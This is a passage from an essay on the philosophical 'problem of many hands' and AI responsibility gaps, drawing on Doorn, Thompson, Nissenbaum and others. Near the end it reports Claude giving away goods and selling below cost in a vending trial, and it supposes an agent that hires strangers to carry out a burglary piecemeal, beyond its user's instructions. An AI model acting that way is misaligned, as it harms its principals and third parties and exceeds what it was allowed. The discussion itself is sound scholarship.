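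The choice of participants is another weakness. Seven of the eight came from the technical partners, and the eighth, from the clinical research centre, was a biomedical engineer. No patients or doctors took part. People can more easily call a distribution fair when much of the work goes to others who are mostly absent. The engineers in the sewage project had also left a problem to another phase. The ALwEN members did better because they at least named the phase and then began to plan it, but the test would have been stronger if the clinical staff and patients had been asked whether they accepted the result.

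Doorn argues that group pressure cannot explain the convergence because the participants assigned the tasks and discussed them anonymously. But she had no comparison group, and she acknowledges that she cannot separate the effect of Rawls's method from the effect of holding a workshop. Eight colleagues who spent the same time discussing the list of tasks without any moral theory might have reached much the same agreement.

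ALwEN was also unusually peaceful. The firms cooperated at a "pre-competitive" stage and chose applications in which none had a particular stake. Doorn expects people to act more strategically when partners compete or when the technology is controversial, as with military equipment. She also accepts that her procedure will not help in cases like Pettit's vote on the safety device, where the trouble comes from the voting rule and not from different ideas of responsibility. Doorn later examined four cases of cross-border water management in *Allocating responsibility for environmental risks* (2017). She treats the allocation of responsibility as a question of how to distribute risk, and considers effectiveness and efficiency as well as fairness.

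The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a more basic objection, that the overlap may be empty. If people disagree about what it means to call a distribution fair, there is little reason to expect them to agree on which distributions are fair, and they may not even agree on the question they need to settle. The overlap was not empty in ALwEN, but the project's members shared only rather general views, mainly about its scope and who should take the lead. Agreement for different reasons may also be fragile. If the clinical partners' workload doubled, someone who had accepted the arrangement as fair might withdraw their support, while someone who had accepted it as efficient might see no reason to change it.

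### Looser networks and responsible people

Zwart's chapter is about an occasional collection, whose members, unlike those of ALwEN, have no common project. His example is a manure-processing facility in the Netherlands, which involved individual farmers, agricultural organisations, the Ministry of Agriculture and the European Community. The reviewer found the manoeuvring hard to follow and wished for a livelier case. But the example suits the chapter, because a farmer can see the common problem and still be unable to solve it alone.

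Members of the Dutch group also analysed power, coordination and control within the network of a manure-processing factory called Promest. These affect whether people can carry out their responsibilities. Telling a farmer to deal with the manure surplus, for instance, does little good if he can neither build a factory nor get his neighbours to use it. In a network like this, sharing out responsibility may also mean giving some people more power or setting up a way for them to coordinate.

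However, no list of tasks will cover everything. The substances in the treated sewage were not yet regulated, so checking for them was nobody's formal duty. Nihlén Fahlquist therefore argues for responsibility-as-virtue, the disposition to take on obligations voluntarily and weigh them with judgment. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book holds that this virtue requires care, moral imagination and practical wisdom, and that professional education should select for and develop these capacities along with technical skill. In the sewage project, an engineer with moral imagination and practical wisdom might have asked what else was in the water and known when to stop and get help.

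Nihlén Fahlquist has since applied virtue ethics to public health. As The Ethics Blog (2022) explains, public health workers are usually further from the people they affect than doctors are from their patients, so they may need imagination and empathy to understand those people's needs. They also have more knowledge and resources than the public, which gives them a responsibility to use that power well. Engineers are often in a similar position, since they may never meet the people who use their designs.

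Nihlén Fahlquist also wants institutions that encourage this virtue, and the tower in Texas shows why they matter. Antenna Engineering feared liability, so a caring engineer there would have had to act against the firm's interests to help Riggers. A rule that protected people who gave safety advice in good faith might have removed that conflict, but better training would not have.

An organisation cannot rely on virtue alone, because two conscientious people may each think the other has taken on a task, and if only one is conscientious, that person may end up doing the work of both. *Collective Responsibility Should be Treated as a Virtue*, a later article from Delft, extends the idea from individuals to groups. The usual theories of group responsibility require joint knowledge, actions and intentions, so they leave out disorganised groups. Treating responsibility as a virtue might let us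 criticise such a group for failing to develop that virtue, although somebody would still have to start organising the group.

### Naming overseers

In his 2017 chapter, Thompson proposes that organisations name people to oversee their structure and answer for its faults. He starts with past failures because he thinks we cannot repair an organisation until we know which failures came from its structure and which from individual mistakes. For this purpose, finding out who made which decisions matters more than punishing anyone.

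Thompson thinks investigators can trace responsibility to individuals more often than most people assume, provided they reject some weak excuses. A common one is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this clears one person, it also clears every possible replacement, and nobody is left. An executive may plead ignorance of a particular mistake, but Thompson asks only whether the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because the staff were rushed. When officials say they had no choice, they usually mean they disliked all their options. Thompson also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. Somebody may be responsible for skipping a safety check even if nobody is responsible for all the damage from an oil spill.

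This is close to Davis's view that people remain responsible for their own contributions. But Thompson accepts that the harm may be far greater than the individual mistakes could together account for. Looking for whoever designed the organisation badly may not help either, since many people will have shaped it over the years. Some will have left, and those who knew about a defect may have had no power to correct it. He therefore wants to appoint overseers to monitor the organisation's structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this job, we will know whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the disaster.

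Thompson argues that an overseer should be independent and knowledgeable. He derives these requirements from the conditions of freedom and knowledge that we apply when holding individuals responsible. An overseer who is under pressure, or who does not understand the organisation, would have an excuse for failing.

One of his examples is the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In April 2010 a rig drilling for BP exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. A national commission traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. Managers had let engineers use riskier pipes than BP's standards called for, and the workers did not know who was in charge of the rig when it exploded. The spill response plan included measures to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf.

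The Minerals Management Service, the government agency that oversaw the drilling, had the conflicting jobs of promoting drilling and keeping it safe. Senior officials were too close to the industry, and some expected to work in it later, but Thompson thinks promoting drilling would probably have taken priority over safety even without corruption. The government later split the agency into three parts to separate these jobs. Thompson also supports the commission's proposal for a citizens' advisory council, whose members would be more willing to challenge the experts.

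The council Thompson recommends, a second body with a different outlook, is meant to ease a tension between his two requirements. The people who know most about drilling tend to have worked with those they regulate and to share their views. Doorn and Nihlén Fahlquist have the same worry about ethicists who join a research team, and they recall Kant's warning that philosophers should not become kings because power would corrupt their judgment. They recommend clear agreements about what the ethicist may report.

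Thompson acknowledges the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more hands, but he answers that the new ones would have precisely defined responsibilities. Adding a higher authority to watch the overseers would raise the question of who watches it, so where possible he prefers bodies of equal rank with different functions, and rules about which has priority when they disagree.

An overseer could have helped ALwEN, since the workshop left nobody with the clear job of checking that all eight tasks got done. The American government could reorganise its own agency, but ALwEN's partners cooperated as equals and had no common superior to appoint an overseer. They would first have had to agree on who should oversee them and with what powers, which would have required a procedure like Doorn's.

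## Many hands in the making and use of AI systems

The firms behind an AI system usually have no common superior either. One firm may train a model, another may build a product on it, and the product may use a tool from a supplier unknown to the first firm. When such a system does harm, writers on AI ethics often speak of a responsibility gap. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced that term in 2004 for a problem that does not depend on how many people are involved.

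### A machine that nobody can predict

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) summarises Matthias's argument. We normally hold manufacturers responsible for defects in their products. But a learning machine can act in ways its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control, so holding the manufacturer responsible seems unfair. Society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

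An inventor who built, trained and used a learning robot alone could face a responsibility gap. The antenna tower in Texas involved many hands but no learning machine. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, distinguishes the responsibility gap from the problem of many hands, while Krook treats many hands as another way of thinking about the gap.

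The difference matters because the 2015 definition requires a responsible collective. The engineer and the planner in the valve example could have foreseen the accident by pooling their knowledge. If nobody could have foreseen what a machine did, even with everyone's knowledge combined, the group has the same excuse as its members, and there is no problem of many hands. The remedies also differ, because sharing information helps only if somebody has the relevant information.

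Still, somebody decided to use the machine. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) discuss the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's paradox that we give up control to software in order to gain control. If software drives more safely than people do, people who want safe roads have a reason to let it drive. They know that the software will sometimes surprise them, even if they cannot know how. When many companies, customers and officials make that choice together, and none of them could have prevented it alone, Matthias's gap may turn out to be a problem of many hands.

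*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a fairly harmless case from 2025, in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did better in Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal and gave away a games console. After the first trial, anyone could have predicted that Claude would make some bad deals, though nobody could have predicted that it would give away a console. The size of the responsibility gap therefore depends on how precisely people must have been able to foresee a harm. Thompson asks only whether an executive should have expected mistakes of that kind, so his test would leave a rather narrow gap.

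### From computer programs to machine learning

Helen Nissenbaum took up the problem of many hands in computing in 1996. She saw it as one of four barriers to accountability:

- **Many hands:** so many people and components contribute to a system that it is hard to find who caused a harm.
- **Bugs:** developers treat errors as inevitable, so nobody answers for them.
- **The computer as scapegoat:** people blame the computer, which cannot bear blame.
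- **Ownership without liability:** firms claim property rights in their software but disclaim responsibility for the damage it does.

Nissenbaum returned to these barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, written with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022). Machine learning adds more hands at every stage. One group may define the problem and choose the data, another may train the model, and others may select the best version and monitor it in use. Many developers also start from another company's trained model, which already has many hands behind it. A bias in the original data can grow at later stages, so that several groups contribute to the same unfair result.

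Machine learning also makes the excuse about bugs more plausible. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its developers can reply that they expected some errors and that the system is performing as promised. But people decided that this error rate was good enough, and somebody can still answer for that decision. Nor do researchers always accept the excuse. Many of them treated unfair discrimination by algorithms as something to correct, when they could have dismissed it as an unavoidable bug.

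Cooper and colleagues think that tracing a harm through all these stages is difficult but technically possible. But knowing who contributed what would not settle who is responsible for the result.

Coeckelbergh's main example is a crash in Arizona in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. The candidates for responsibility include the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the state that allowed the tests. Coeckelbergh adds that there are "many things" as well as many hands, because a faulty sensor can give bad data to software that works properly. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign over time, because people may develop face recognition for medical purposes, for example, and others may later use it for police surveillance.

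Some writers respond that responsibility for AI is distributed. Coeckelbergh agrees but points out that this does not tell us how to distribute it. He mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages in 2016 after talking to Twitter users. One analysis of the case mainly blames the people who designed and released Tay, and Coeckelbergh does not quite see why the users should be so much less responsible.

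Most of these authors use the term "problem of many hands" without the Dutch analysis. Cooper and colleagues build on Nissenbaum and do not cite the 2015 book, and Coeckelbergh cites van de Poel and his co-authors only for the phrase. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023), in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, borrow a definition from van de Poel and Zwart and distinguish backward-looking from forward-looking versions, but they use the idea to help explain why people treat others worse when they never see them.

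Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, cite the book among earlier classifications but derive their own four meanings of responsibility from Hart: causal, role, legal liability and moral responsibility. Because they treat liability as purely legal, their list has no separate place for a moral obligation to compensate someone. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) use a related method. They map everyone's tasks in developing and operating a system, and look for tasks that nobody has, that two people have or that nobody has communicated. They apply this to the Arizona crash and to a system that predicts complications of diabetes. The method resembles Doorn's test of completeness, but covers the whole life of a product.

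### Blame is only one of the gaps

On Nissenbaum's account, people are accountable when they step forward to answer for a harm for which they are to blame, so if nobody is to blame, nobody can be accountable.

Van de Poel and Sand distinguish having to answer for an action from being to blame for it. In their example, you suddenly slap the person you are talking to, and she asks why. You explain that a medical condition makes your arm jerk. This clears you of blame, but it was still fair of her to ask, because she had good reason to suspect that you were in control. If you have hurt her, it also seems right that you should call a doctor once you regain control, although you could not have prevented the slap. Philosophers disagree about this last point. Hart thought that moral liability requires blame, whereas Tony Honoré thought that causing the harm may sometimes be enough.

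So people who lose control to a machine may no longer be blameworthy but may still be accountable, and perhaps liable. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem similarly. A culpability gap arises when nobody is to blame. A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain to one another what they did with a system's help, and a public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens. The fourth gap, in active responsibility, arises when the people who make or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm or unable to carry it out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that poor organisation or bad laws can cause these gaps, even with systems that do not learn. Unlike the Dutch list, theirs does not treat liability as a separate category.

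In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible practice we can adapt to include new technological entities. Porter and colleagues would not include them, because they think an AI system cannot choose to act differently. But Tigard's argument does not have to depend on machines being responsible. It is quite persuasive about accountability, since we can change who must give explanations and to whom. But no change in our practices makes it fair to blame someone who could not have known what would happen, so the argument is less persuasive about blame.

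Some philosophers would rather keep the responsibility gap. Ryan and colleagues describe one argument for it, that it spares people unfair blame, but reply that unclear responsibilities expose people to unfair blame and make it harder to learn from accidents. Both sides could be right if it is worth closing the gap in obligation while leaving the gap in blame.

### An agent that rejected Spanish students

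An invented case shows how someone can be responsible in one of the five meanings but not in another. A university builds an AI agent (a system that can carry out a series of actions with little supervision) to sort applications. The agent runs on a large AI firm's model and uses a small software firm's tool to convert foreign grades. The software firm wrote the tool for admissions staff. If the tool does not recognise a certificate, it gives a zero, which any clerk would query. The AI firm knows that its model tends to accept whatever numbers it gets from a tool, but has never heard of this one. The university tested the agent on last year's applications, and the tool recognised every certificate. Then Spain changes its school certificate. The tool gives zeros for the new certificate, and the agent accepts them and rejects 200 qualified Spanish applicants.

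The model and the tool both did what their makers would have expected, so this is not the gap that Matthias described. The three organisations could have foreseen the rejections by pooling what they knew.

**Blameworthiness.** Each organisation could have prevented the harm, so none can claim that its actions made no difference. Ignorance is a better excuse, but it is weakest for the university, because only the university knew that software would be using a tool written for people. If the university should have tried an unfamiliar certificate, it was negligent, and there is no problem of many hands. If that was too much to expect, perhaps none of the three is individually to blame. Whether they are to blame together then depends on whether we could reasonably have expected them to exchange information. That expectation seems plausible for the university and its suppliers, but much less so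 for the two suppliers, who had no dealings with each other.

**Accountability.** The applicants can ask for an explanation without settling any of this. Coeckelbergh argues that the people who develop and use AI owe reasons to those it affects, so it is not enough for the developers to understand the system themselves. The university can explain that the agent read a zero as a grade, but only the software firm can explain why the zero was there. Cooper and colleagues adopt Mark Bovens's view that accountability requires someone to have an enforceable obligation to answer to a "forum", such as a regulator or a committee. The software firm has no such obligation to the applicants.

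**Obligation.** The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, who use the systems. The university is both a provider and a deployer here, and the Act lists access to education among its high-risk uses. But Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some types, including admissions, and August 2028 for others. The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since August 2025, so the AI firm already has duties concerning its model, while the university's main duties concerning the agent have not yet begun.

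The software firm may escape the Act's duties for providers even after 2027. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the makers of agents' tools often count as neither model providers nor system providers, which they call perhaps the "thorniest" many-hands problem with agents. The Act mostly leaves it to the provider of a high-risk system to agree terms with its suppliers. But under a recent amendment, if one firm turns another's general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose the system's known failure modes and allow testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt the system that way.

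The university may be unable to carry out even a clear duty. Robert Goodin, whom van de Poel and Sand quote, holds that seeing to something requires satisfying yourself that a process will bring it about, checking on the process from time to time and changing it if it fails. The university can check a sample of rejections, but it cannot monitor changes to the tool unless the software firm lets it. Porter and colleagues consider a responsibility appropriate only if the person who has it can fulfil it with the support available.

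When many agents from different firms deal with one another, no firm can obtain all the information it needs. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore suggest pooling what the Act already requires firms to report, for instance in the EU's AI Office. The office would then be the kind of overseer Thompson recommends, and he says overseers must be knowledgeable. In late 2025 it had about 125 staff and paid between $52,000 and $109,000 for senior technical work. METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, offered between $200,000 and $340,000 for technical jobs.

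**Virtue.** Nobody had a duty to ask whether the tool was fair to Spanish students, but a thoughtful person at any of the three organisations might have asked. There was a reason to ask even before the certificate changed. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin point out that only one student in twenty in Spain gets the highest grade, so a simple conversion can underrate Spanish applicants. Van de Poel and Sand argue that people may take on forward-looking responsibility for something they do not yet control, and then try to gain control of it. For example, the software firm might notice that agents had begun using its tool and replace the zero with an error message.

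Fear of blame can discourage this. In *Varieties of responsibility*, an earlier article about innovators, van de Poel and Sand (2018) recognise that people are less willing to learn about a product's defects when others will blame them for its failures. They think responsible innovation depends above all on accountability, virtue and a willingness to take responsibility. A software firm that expected a lawsuit might prefer not to know who was using its tool, much as Antenna Engineering preferred not to look at Riggers' plans.

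**Liability.** Some of the rejected students may have lost a year, and somebody should put that right whether or not anyone was at fault. The AI Act gives them no right to sue, so they would have to rely on other laws. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for harms that many hands produce, which means victims do not have to prove fault. They would place it on whoever is best able to prevent the harm, so that victims do not bear the losses caused by bad luck. Here that is probably the university, which could reconsider the applications, compensate the students and perhaps recover some of the money from its suppliers.

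The law can also hold the wrong person responsible. Ryan and colleagues warn that the person operating an AI system can become a "liability sink", who takes the blame for results that he did not produce and may not understand. Suppose a clerk had to approve hundreds of the agent's decisions each day. Making the clerk answer for the rejections would formally close the gap, but the clerk could have done less to prevent them than any of the three organisations.

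### Crimes without a guilty mind

Krook extends strict liability to criminal law because he is worried about agents that hire people through online platforms. One platform, RentAHuman, already lets agents advertise physical jobs, and one agent asked for somebody to bring its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club. An agent could divide a burglary into equally innocent errands, with one person photographing a door, another renting a van and a third collecting a parcel. None of them would know enough to recognise the crime. The agent would have the whole plan, but the law does not regard software as capable of a guilty mind, and the user may have asked only for something legal.

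Here both problems occur together. The agent exceeded its instructions in a way the user may not have foreseen, and it divided knowledge of the crime among people who had never met. Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, and for developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk. He would reserve offences that require intent for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards.

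This would give prosecutors somebody to charge, but it is harder to defend than making the university pay. Compensation can be a fair way to share a loss that nobody deserved, but people usually take a criminal conviction to mean that the convicted person deserves blame. The person who rented the van may have done nothing to deserve it.
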